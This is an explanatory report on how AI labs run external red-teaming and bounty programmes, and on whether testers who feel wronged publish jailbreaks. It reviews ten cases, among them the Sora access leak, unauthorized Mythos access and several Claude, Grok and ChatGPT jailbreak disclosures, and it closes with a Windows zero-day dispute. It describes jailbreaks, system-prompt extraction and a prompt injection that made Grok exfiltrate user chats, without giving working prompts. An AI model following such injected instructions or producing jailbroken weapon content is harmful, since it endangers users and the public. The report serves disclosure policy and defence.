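# When outside AI testers feel wronged: unfair treatment, leaked jailbreaks and how labs should run their researcher programmes

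## Who tests AI models from outside, and what they could release

AI labs, the companies that build the largest AI models, put safeguards on their models before releasing them. They train the models to refuse certain requests and add filters that screen inputs and outputs. These safeguards fail often enough that labs also ask outsiders to attack them, which is called red teaming, a term from military exercises. An external tester is anyone outside a lab's staff who probes its models, whether or not the lab asked them to.

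These testers mostly look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that researchers have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models. A tester who finds one knows something the lab wants to keep private, at least until it has a fix. The tester may want money, credit or just an answer to an email. If the tester and the lab fall out, the tester still has the jailbreak. Anyone who runs a testing programme would like to know how often testers publish jailbreaks because they feel wronged, and whether treating them better would prevent it.

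### Why labs look beyond their own staff

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for using outside testers, drawn from OpenAI's own campaigns. First, outsiders notice risks that staff had not thought of. People testing GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the voice of the person talking to it. Second, they find ways around existing safeguards. Testers got past the defences against sexual images in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and the company strengthened them before launch. Third, some testers have knowledge that a software company lacks, such as knowledge of medicine or of a particular region's politics. Fourth, an outside assessment carries more weight than a company's assessment of itself.

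Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external testers who together spoke 45 languages and had several months with unfinished versions, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that outside testers are needed because many of the worst failures depend on a language, a region or a technical specialty, and no single company's team covers them all. Microsoft was announcing its own programme, with unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs and a network of outside specialists, so it had some reason to overstate the need, but its point about languages is hard to dispute.

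Good testers may also be getting scarcer. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a company that runs jailbreaking competitions for the large labs. In its first competition, in 2024, clever entrants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Labs have since made their models much more robust, and the targets are now agents, systems that browse the web and act for a user. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. He has a commercial interest in this claim because his company sells red teaming. If he is right, few other people could have found a jailbreak that a tester finds today, which makes it more valuable to the lab and to anyone else who wants it.

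### Four groups of testers

Invited experts get the deepest access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gives outside evaluators early versions of a model, and sometimes a helpful-only model, which answers any request however harmful. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions Claude models that ran without their cyber safeguards in a third party's test environment and, separately, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. These testers can learn how a model behaves without safeguards, which ordinary users cannot.

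In return they sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing specified information, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The company offers to pay them and says payment never depends on the results. They also need the lab to invite them back, because their work depends on access to unreleased models. Even established testers have limited influence. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that labs listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

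Bounty hunters work on different terms. A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reported flaws that meet stated rules. Software firms have long used bounties, and Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, a study written in 2023, proposed extending the idea to bad behaviour by AI models. Under its definition, hunters earn rewards for the issues they find and draw no base salary. This causes most of the trouble, because hunters do the work and hand over the result before they learn whether the lab thinks it counts.

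The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March excludes jailbreaks. The company instead accepts them through occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, both OpenAI and Anthropic require bounty hunters to apply, be accepted and sign an NDA.

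Most hunters see only the public model. Gray Swan's open contests, which offered $300,000 in prizes in the latest round and draw on a community of about 15,000 people, use models with their safeguards on. The company also runs private contests, some with the safeguards off, and Kahn notes that it vets those entrants and has them sign NDAs. Hunters can also hold more than prompts. Waqas (2026), in *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*, reports that a start-up reached an internal OpenAI code repository.

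Another group is contractors and the staff of outside vendors, who produce and grade test material or run systems that the lab relies on. Many never deal with the lab directly. Mercor, a company that recruits people to train and evaluate AI models, has closed its *AI Red-Teamer* listing and now directs applicants to a general pool. People in that pool work as independent contractors, are paid weekly, and may have a project shortened or ended early. They depend on the vendor for their next project and indirectly on the lab for there to be any projects. If they have a dispute over pay, it is with the vendor, but the knowledge or login they hold concerns the lab.

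Access is the main advantage this group can have over a typical bounty hunter. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a contractor's access helped a private chat group reach a model Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies.

The last group is independent testers, who work without an invitation from the lab. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, most of them in their own time. They included professors, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Independent testers know what anyone can learn from using the public model, plus whatever other enthusiasts have shared. They have not signed an NDA, but they have accepted the lab's usage policy, and probing for harmful answers breaks it.

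Some companies offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that such promises may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Independent testers therefore depend on the lab to keep their accounts open and read their reports. The lab has little leverage over them because it offers no fee that it could withhold.

People move between these groups. The top performer in Gray Swan's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne, and the company now invites its best entrants to do paid work for clients. The same person may therefore have a public jailbreak from one role and confidential knowledge from another. They can also still resent a rejected bounty claim when they start a job that gives them much better access.

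### What can get out, and what a lab can take back

A lab can partly undo the release of a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say a lab can usually fix one once it knows about it, and that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Google is less confident and has said that such fixes need long-term work across disciplines. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed in the winter of 2022 to 2023 found that a prompt that worked one day might fail the next, because companies kept updating the models. Attackers have also had time to improve since then.

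Fixing one jailbreak may leave many others working. In research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, one of the two combined simple, already public techniques and tried them on four leading models. Two of the models had universal jailbreaks, numbering from the tens into the hundreds. A fix at one lab also doesn't protect other labs' models, and some jailbreaks work across vendors. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* discusses some that researchers found on small open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and that then worked on frontier systems.

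An elicitation method is harder to take back. It brings out an ability that a model does not show in ordinary use, perhaps through extra training or better tools, and it can work without any safeguard failing. OpenAI used one before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, training the model further to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology or hacking. It gave outside assessors details of the approach so that they could criticise it, and also published an account of the work. If an assessor had worked out a stronger method and released it after the launch, OpenAI could not have changed the copies already on other people's computers. When a model runs only on the lab's own servers, the lab can restrict further training or add filters, but the ability is still in the model and the technique may work on somebody else's model.

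A model-access exploit is a way to use a model, or a version of it, without authorisation. It might be a shared login or a flaw in the software around the model. The lab has its best remedies here, because it can revoke the key, close the account and repair the flaw once it notices the exploit. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the group that reached Anthropic's restricted model got in on the day of the announcement and still had access when Bloomberg reported on it later that month. If someone copies the model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, revoking a key won't stop them from using it.

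None of these remedies affects what people have already extracted. If a jailbreak yields usable instructions for a chemical weapon, the lab can patch the model the same afternoon, but anyone who saved the instructions still has them. Ahmad and colleagues list this among the risks of red teaming itself, since exposing a little-known technique can speed up misuse. The harm from a release depends much more on how long the model stays unpatched and what the answers are about than on how clever the technique was.

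### Why people publish

Barton-Cooper and Gleave list retaliation as one of several reasons dissatisfied researchers publish, along with wanting attention and wanting to force a quick fix. Software security has a long history of pressure for fixes, and two competing customs for disclosing flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, called the embargo. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details without waiting for the vendor. Someone who switches from coordinated to full disclosure after months of silence may be angry, or may have concluded that nothing else works.

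Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market. The buyer would presumably want nobody else to have it, so the sale may never lead to a public release.

Curiosity and fun were the most common motives in the interviews by Inie and colleagues. Some people acted on principle: one wanted the public to see that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, did not have the technology under control. Others wanted a reputation. One hoped to be hired to do this work, and another recalled a post that about 100,000 people had seen. Security companies seek a reputation too, as marketing, and a break-in at a famous lab may bring in business worth more than the bounty. Most of the interviewees had been sharing their attacks openly, so the study is little guide to people who sell what they find or hold a private grudge.

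A single act can serve most of these motives at once. For example, a tester might find a jailbreak out of curiosity and submit it for the money. The lab rates it minor and pays nothing. The tester believes it is serious, complains, hears nothing for two months and posts it. The post warns the public, embarrasses the lab and may force a fix. It also brings the tester followers and perhaps a job offer. The tester will probably say the aim was to warn the public, while the lab will probably say it was about the money. Both could be telling the truth, and readers couldn't tell from the post which motive came first.

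### When a release counts as grievance-driven

A grievance-driven release is a publication that follows a complaint about treatment and would probably not have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so a case counts only if it meets three conditions.

1. **The tester and the company had a prior relationship.** A contract counts, and so does a bounty submission or a report that nobody answered. A stranger who posts a jailbreak on launch day may dislike the company, but the company has not yet treated them in any way at all.
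2. **The tester complained before publishing.** The complaint has to concern treatment, such as pay, credit, a ban or silence. Saying that the model is unsafe is a different complaint. One that surfaces only afterwards is weak evidence, because a person facing criticism or a lawyer's letter has every reason to discover a grievance.
3. **No stronger motive explains the act.** This condition takes the most judgement, and the best guide is what the person usually does. Inie and colleagues describe public exposés within hours of each big company's model release. Someone who posts a jailbreak for every new model would very likely have posted this one too, quarrel or no quarrel.

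The test will miss cases because people complain in private, and because an anonymous leaker fails the first condition, since nobody can identify them. A short list of confirmed cases is therefore a minimum, and it is poor evidence that grievances rarely lead to leaks.

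## Which AI leaks came from grievance

Ten AI cases between November 2024 and December 2026 look enough like grievance-driven releases to test against the three conditions. One fits well. In November 2024 a group of artists gave the public access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video model, in protest at how the company had treated them. Two more arguably fit. In the other seven, the people involved had no known complaint about their treatment, would probably have published anyway, or had a real complaint but still withheld the dangerous part.

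### The Sora leak

Sora makes short videos from written descriptions. OpenAI first showed it in February 2024 and gave about 300 artists access before the public. On 26 November, some of those artists put up a page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the page let anyone make videos with Sora. They posted an open letter with it.

Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained about pay and control in *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*. They wrote that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback unpaid for a company valued at $150 billion. In return, a few would win a competition and have their films screened. OpenAI's team also had to approve every output before an artist could share it. The group had joined on the promise of being "early testers, red teamers and creative partners" and now believed that OpenAI was using them to persuade the world that artists liked Sora. They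 did not object to AI as an artistic tool, and pointed out that OpenAI probably would not have invited them if they had.

The page worked for about three hours. OpenAI then suspended early access for all the artists, including those uninvolved in the protest. A spokesperson told Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. The company also said it would continue to support artists through grants and events. OpenAI said it required only that artists use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details during development, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024).

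That reply doesn't really contradict the letter. Unpaid work can be voluntary, and an approval rule is one way to keep details confidential. The two sides mostly agreed about what the terms were but disagreed about whether they were fair.

The artists released only access to Sora. Their page passed requests to OpenAI's own servers, so the company could cut it off. Visitors made clips of up to ten seconds, and TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* mentions one of a drug-fuelled techno club. Videos like these can deceive or offend people, but they don't help anyone build a weapon.

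The artists clearly had a relationship with OpenAI, and pay and control are both matters of treatment. The timing fits less well, because they published the complaint and the access together, and their letter mentions no earlier protest to the company. On a strict reading, the test requires the complaint to come first, so the Sora leak fails it. But the artists stated their grievance before anyone had criticised them, so they were not inventing an excuse.

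They had other motives too. They wanted OpenAI to be more open, they recommended open-source video tools, and the protest brought them attention. Still, the grievance most likely caused the release, because people who had accepted the invitation and liked the technology would have had little reason to act against the programme if they had been happy with it.

Fewer than twenty named artists and collectives signed the original letter, along with an unknown number of anonymous testers. Everyone else in the programme had received the same offer, and most of them apparently took no public action. That is only slightly reassuring for a lab, because one person with a working login could have caused the same leak.

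### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was probably the most dangerous thing anyone got access to in these ten cases. A private chat group reached the model on 7 April 2026, although Anthropic had restricted it for safety reasons. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that, in testing, the model found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working exploits.

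SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group combined this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, the recruitment company. That member therefore had the kind of relationship with the lab that the test requires, though indirectly, through the contractor.

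The group has made no known complaint about pay, credit or anything else. It belongs to a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. Its source told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play around with new models, not to wreak havoc, according to extracts in the Slashdot post *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. They had asked Mythos for things like simple websites and avoided cybersecurity prompts, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

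Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software, an application security firm, suggested to SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had worked as a challenge, much like a hacking competition. That explanation fits a hobby group well. The incident was only loosely a leak, because the group showed a reporter screenshots and a live demonstration but never made a public release and, as far as we know, gave nobody else access.

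However, the evidence about motive is thin. It comes from one person, who asked to stay anonymous for fear of reprisal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Curiosity is also the most flattering explanation that someone who has misused a work login could give. They could have had a grudge as well, which would be harder to admit.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. If the stated motive is true, paying the contractor's staff better or answering their emails faster would have made no difference. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. On that view, the problem was how many people had access, regardless of how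 they felt about Anthropic.

### Pliny the Liberator and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public model with the same underlying abilities as its restricted Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Shortly afterwards Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous figure well known for jailbreaking AI models, announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. His screenshots showed answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. He also posted what he said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic has never confirmed the text is genuine.

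Anthropic denied that this was a meaningful jailbreak. Its strongest protections are classifiers, separate programs that screen for the most dangerous requests, and the company said that talking the model out of a refusal leaves them in place. It told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that anyone could find. A wider review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce something truly dangerous. Anthropic was judging its own product, although it had usage records that outsiders could not check.

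Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*, a summary of an interview with Pliny and a colleague, recounts that Pliny entered an earlier Anthropic jailbreaking challenge, ran into a bug in its interface, and then called for the challenge data to be open to everyone. The interview also covers the argument that heavy guardrails make models less capable and less creative. Someone looking for a grievance could infer one from these details.

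The Fable 5 jailbreak would be a weak example of a leak caused by grievance. The tester who posted it wanted the data to be open, which is a view about how the field should work, and disliked guardrails, which is a complaint about the model. SecurityWeek doesn't report him complaining around the time of the post that Anthropic had treated him badly. He had also published a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so he wasn't singling out Anthropic. He believes in open publication and regularly practises it, so he would very likely have published a Fable 5 jailbreak even if the earlier challenge had gone perfectly.

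The post may still have done Anthropic serious harm. On 12 June the company disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a US export-control directive, and 0DIN, a bounty network for AI flaws, says Pliny's post was the immediate cause. This is doubtful. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic describing the evidence behind the order as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which doesn't sound much like Pliny's sweeping claim. Amazon also had a separate finding about the same model.

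### Testers with a complaint who held back

Rich Barton-Cooper had better grounds for resentment than Pliny. In September 2025 he was working at MATS, an AI safety research programme, on software that generates examples of AI systems misbehaving. He planned to publish the code, but then noticed that with a few hours' work he could turn one of its prompts into a universal jailbreak that worked on models from several companies.

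In October he reported it to xAI, which makes the Grok models and now trades as SpaceXAI, using the address that the company's bounty programme gives for problems with its models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the report included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

His next actions are the best evidence against the idea that ignored testers lash out. In 2026 he published a general account that listed the already public techniques his prompt drew on and gave test results for 23 models from seven companies. The nine most vulnerable models complied fully with 84% to 100% of the harmful test requests. He withheld the prompt and the details of how its parts fitted together from the published account, but gave the prompt to the affected labs he could reach. He offered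 a fuller version of the account to other affected labs and to government AI safety institutes. He also publicly named xAI and complained about its silence.

He had already dealt with the company, which never answered his report, and he had a complaint about how he was treated. He expressed that complaint by arguing for better reporting channels. The severity of the finding seems to have made him more careful, and he withheld a prompt he had once planned to publish as part of his code.

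It is unclear how far this case generalises. Barton-Cooper manages research in a field where posting a working chemical-weapons jailbreak would seriously damage his career, and he had a respectable outlet for his frustration. An anonymous hobbyist has neither that career risk nor that outlet. When Barton-Cooper later retested the prompt, newer Grok models resisted it much better. xAI may have fixed the problem without telling him. If so, it got little credit for the fix and left him with the impression that nobody had read his report.

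Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, also complained and stayed within the rules. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), published on Bugcrowd, the platform that runs OpenAI's bounty, describes how he reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT had exposed other users' private data, and what he calls a triage failure in the handling of his report. According to Bugcrowd, the report was reopened and validated at the highest priority, OpenAI fixed the flaw and Uzonyi received $2,000. Nobody can know what he would have done if the rejection had stood, but reopening the report gave him a reason to keep working within the programme.

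### Publications after silence or dismissal

Five other cases involve researchers who reported a flaw, got no useful response and went public.

- xAI spent several weeks asking a researcher about flaws in Grok and then closed every report as "Informational", after which the researcher published them in December 2024, as Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, recounts.
- Mindgard, a British AI security start-up, reported a failure of ChatGPT's image safeguards to OpenAI in May 2026 and published on 22 June, apparently still without an answer, according to Malwarebytes.
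- The same firm reported a similar failure in Grok on 12 June, received an automated reply that day and published on 14 July, according to the timeline in Mindgard (2026).
- xAI learned in June 2026 of a Grok flaw that exposed users' chats, and the flaw was still open when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared on 20 August; OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) names the finder as Adversa AI.
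- A researcher who had described several jailbreaks in July, including two that worked on Claude and that Anthropic marked "resolved", found one still working shortly before the company's stock market listing and says Anthropic did not answer, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) on 5 December.

Most people resent being ignored, but it is hard to attribute all five to grievance because researchers who practise coordinated disclosure usually publish in the end anyway. A lab that answers promptly may not prevent publication, but it can affect whether the flaw still works when the details come out.

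Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Mindgard asks companies to acknowledge a report within seven days. If a company doesn't respond to at least three contact attempts over 30 days or more, Mindgard may bring in an outside coordinator, and it proceeds towards publication if the company still hasn't acknowledged the report. The Grok post appeared 32 days after the report, so this schedule could explain its timing without any grievance.

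Mindgard also has a business to promote, and it gave the Grok story to Axios as an exclusive. But Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused the prompt in the outlet's own tests. Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually get through. SpaceXAI did not comment.

OpenAI's handling of the ChatGPT report gives researchers a more practical reason to publish. Mindgard had apparently heard nothing from the company, but when the BBC asked about the images, OpenAI replied that it had added safeguards. Any researcher who followed the story could reasonably conclude that going to a journalist gets a faster fix than reporting the problem to the company. A researcher with no grievance could therefore publish simply to put pressure on the company.

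The December 2024 Grok case comes closer to grievance. The researcher said they went public because xAI had dismissed their reports, and wrote that doing so was "essential to raise awareness". Dismissing weeks of work is certainly part of how xAI treated the researcher, but the stated aim was to warn users, and the researcher might well have published even after a fix.

The Claude case is arguable for a different reason. The complaint is clearly about being ignored, but the researcher had described the jailbreaks months earlier. At most, the grievance prompted the disclosure that one of them still worked.

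Four of the ten cases concern Grok. Barton-Cooper and Mindgard wrote to the same xAI safety address eight months apart, and each got only an automated reply. Two reports are a small sample, but they make it less likely that xAI failed to follow up because of a single lost email.

### The ten cases compared

| Case | Relationship | Prior complaint | What came out | Other motives | Harm | Grievance-driven? |
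|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, November 2024 | Invited, unpaid testers | Pay and control, published with the release | About three hours of access | Openness, attention | All testers lost access for a time; no dangerous capability released | Yes |
| Grok flaws, December 2024 | Reports closed as "Informational" | Dismissal, stated on publication | Details of the flaws | Warning users | None known | Arguable |
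| Barton-Cooper's report to xAI, October 2025 | Unanswered report | Silence | General account and test results, without the prompt | Better reporting channels | None known | No, he withheld the jailbreak |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Worker at an Anthropic contractor | None known | Access within a private group | Curiosity, the challenge | None known, but a dangerous model | No |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Entrant in an earlier challenge | Openness and guardrails, not treatment | Screenshots and an alleged system prompt | Belief in open publication | Disputed; possible part in the model's suspension | No |
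| ChatGPT images, June 2026 | Apparently unanswered report | Silence | Account of the jailbreak | Publication policy, marketing | Graphic images | Probably not |
| Grok images, July 2026 | Automated reply only | Silence | Account of the jailbreak | Publication policy, marketing | Graphic images | Probably not |
| Uzonyi's report to OpenAI, 2026 | Bounty hunter | Poor triage | Account on the bounty platform | Credit, warning others | None known from publication | No, he used the official channel |
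| Grok chats, August 2026 | Report without a fix | None known | Details of an open flaw | Warning users, marketing | Private data at risk | No evidence of it |
| Claude jailbreak, December 2026 | Report marked "resolved" | Unanswered messages | News that it still worked | Warning the public | None known | Arguable |

The one clear grievance case did little damage, and neither of the two most alarming discoveries, access to Mythos and Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, led to a public release. None of the ten cases resembles the recent run of Windows exploits that a researcher published during a dispute with Microsoft. The AI cases give labs more reason to worry about poorly controlled logins and unread reports than about revenge.

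### What the record leaves out

These are cases that reached the press or that someone wrote up, so they are not a representative sample. Journalists like a quarrel, so an angry letter to "corporate AI overlords" had a good chance of making the news, which would make grievance look too common. But grievance would also look too rare, because a tester who quietly passes a prompt to friends after a rejected claim will almost never be reported. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

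Many leaks may never become public. The public learned about the Mythos group two weeks after it gained access, because somebody talked to a reporter. The same source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Some jailbreaks stay private too. 0DIN says it already held 11 that worked on Fable 5 when Pliny's made headlines, compared with 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. 0DIN sells a scanning tool, so it benefits from large numbers, but its count still suggests that the jailbreaks people post on X are a small part of those in circulation.

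Testers who feel wronged and say nothing are even harder to find. Some have signed agreements that make complaining risky. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's bounty terms, under which the NDA covers communications as well as prompts and findings. A tester who published the emails from a dispute could therefore breach the NDA without revealing any jailbreak. Others never sign up. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological risks, one commenter on the forum Hacker News said the work was well within their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". The lab loses whatever that person would have found, and there is no leak to show it.

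To work out how often grievance leads to a release, we would need to know how many testers felt badly treated. Mindgard's *Disclosures* comes nearest to a usable total. It lists 156 flaws reported to 24 vendors, which accepted 132 and confirmed fixes for 98. But this is one company's list, it includes many ordinary software flaws, and we can't infer how a finder felt from the fact that a vendor hasn't accepted a flaw. The labs are better placed to find out, because they know which reports they rejected or never answered and could check how many of those findings later became public.

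## How a dispute with Microsoft led to months of exploit releases

Software security has a much better documented case of a researcher with a grievance than any in AI. Between April and November 2026, a researcher who called himself Nightmare Eclipse published at least thirteen exploits for Windows and its built-in security tools, plus several for other companies' products. The exploits used zero-days, flaws that are public or in use before the vendor has a fix. He complained about Microsoft throughout. In September he identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, who had once worked at the Microsoft Security Response Center, the department that receives flaw reports from outside researchers.

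### From BlueHammer to SignDrop

He began on 2 April with BlueHammer, an exploit for Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows. Just before publishing it, he wrote that someone had broken an agreement and left him "homeless with nothing", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns*. He released two more Defender exploits that month and three Windows exploits in May.

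GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, removed his account on about 23 May, and its competitor GitLab banned him a few days later, Notebookcheck reports. The stated reason for the GitHub removal was that he had broken its policy by posting weaponised code, according to CPO Magazine. He then threatened another release for 14 July, the day of a monthly Microsoft security update. The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more* quotes his promise to "make sure your bones are shattered that day".

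Microsoft condemned the releases on 27 May in a blog post that also mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit, which brings cases against cybercriminals. Many researchers took this as a threat to prosecute people for publishing flaws. On 1 June the company said it did not intend to act against anyone for conducting or publishing security research, but would still work with the police when someone broke the law and did real harm. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* describes both statements.

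RoguePlanet came out hours after Microsoft's June update, according to *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day* (Constantin, 2026). *Microsoft's bug-hunting nemesis extends vendetta with more zero-day attacks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that GreatXML appeared the same week. He kept his promise about 14 July, publishing LegacyHive about half an hour after Microsoft's update, according to *Nightmare Eclipse récidive* (Clubic, 2026). Microsoft normally fixes flaws once a month, so an exploit that appears just after an update may work for weeks.

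In early September he released exploits for other vendors' products (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*). He revealed his name the following weekend and released another exploit later that month (Kovacs, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*). SignDrop followed on 10 November and was still the latest reported release in early December. Microsoft had not patched it by 18 November, according to *SignDrop Windows* (Fernandez, 2026).

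| Release | Date in 2026 | Target | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer | 2 April | Defender | April |
| RedSun | April | Defender | May |
| UnDefend | April | Defender | May |
| YellowKey | May | BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption | June |
| GreenPlasma | May | Windows | June |
| MiniPlasma | May | Windows | June |
| RoguePlanet | 9–10 June | Defender | July, but incomplete |
| GreatXML | By 12 June | BitLocker | None by 13 August |
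| LegacyHive | 14 July | Windows | None by 13 August |
| ShieldBreak | 11–12 August | Defender | By 8 September, but incomplete |
| Three exploits | By 7 September | Avast, CrowdStrike and Nvidia products | Unclear |
| ShieldCrash | 8 September | Defender | Unclear |
| A further exploit | By 22 September | Defender | Unclear |
| SignDrop | 10 November | Windows | None by 18 November |

Attackers used the first three exploits, BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend, in real intrusions. The security firm Huntress had seen this by late April, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Dispute with Security Researcher Escalates as Sides Trade Threats*. Microsoft confirmed this in its advisories, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists all three in its catalogue of exploited flaws. In mid-September they were still the only flaws of his in the catalogue, so there was no official confirmation by then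 that attackers had used any of the later ones.

Most of the exploits help someone who is already on a computer gain full control of it, so an attacker first needs another way in. TechRadar reports that GreenPlasma needed a lot of extra work to become reliable, and that other people struggled to reproduce some of the early Defender exploits. UnDefend had a severity score of only 4.0 out of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*, but attackers still used it.

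### What he alleged and what is confirmed

In the spring he said Microsoft had withheld bounty payments, removed his credit from at least one advisory and deleted the account he used to report flaws. He also accused the company of ignoring and humiliating him. Nobody outside the dispute has confirmed his claims about the payments or the credit.

The claim that Microsoft disabled the account is better supported. SecurityWeek states it as fact, but it is unclear whether this happened before BlueHammer, in which case it could have helped cause the releases, or afterwards, in response to them.

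The two sides also disagree about whether Microsoft had any warning. The researcher claimed that he had reported BlueHammer and that the company had mishandled it. *Identität des Sicherheitsforschers Nightmare Eclipse gelüftet?* (Born, 2026) says Microsoft had told the researcher that a flaw he reported did not qualify for a bounty. Microsoft said nobody had given it details of the published flaws before their release. Born's account and Microsoft's could both be true if the rejected report concerned a different flaw, but then the researcher's claim about BlueHammer would be wrong.

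*Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) details the story Naceri told in September about losing his job. He was working for the response centre in Germany in September 2024 when his managers told him he would have to leave. Tom Gallagher, a vice president there, wrote in an email that the security team was concerned Naceri had put customers at risk by telling outsiders about a vulnerability. Naceri says Microsoft never told him which outsiders or when, even in court. He turned down a settlement offer that eventually reached €55,000 plus a year's salary, and sued for unfair dismissal in Cologne. He says he lost after about two years and spent more than $200,000.

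WinFuture's *Ex-MS-Angestellter aus Deutschland* (2026) reports that Naceri refused the offer of money because Microsoft would not promise to help him stay in Germany, where he said he had been a few months away from permanent residence. He also described extreme isolation and said he was receiving psychiatric treatment.

He supported this part of his account by publishing the email and his March 2025 notice letter, which gives no reason for the dismissal. He is the main source for the settlement talks and the court hearings. Microsoft had not responded publicly by mid-September. His claims about the payments and the credit warrant caution because he is the only source for them and has withdrawn an earlier claim, admitting that Microsoft had never sued him.

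### Whether such releases are ever justifiable

Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) mainly argues that publishing working exploit code before the vendor can fix a flaw gives attackers a head start, and it calls the practice "never justifiable". Microsoft added that its staff had been working around the clock on fixes and that anyone could still report flaws through its portal, whatever their past dealings with the company.

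The three exploited flaws are strong evidence that the releases put people at risk. Microsoft's customers, who hadn't dismissed Naceri or withheld money from him, had to deal with the intruders. He seems to have understood this, as he told Microsoft in one post that "you're making everyone else pay for it".

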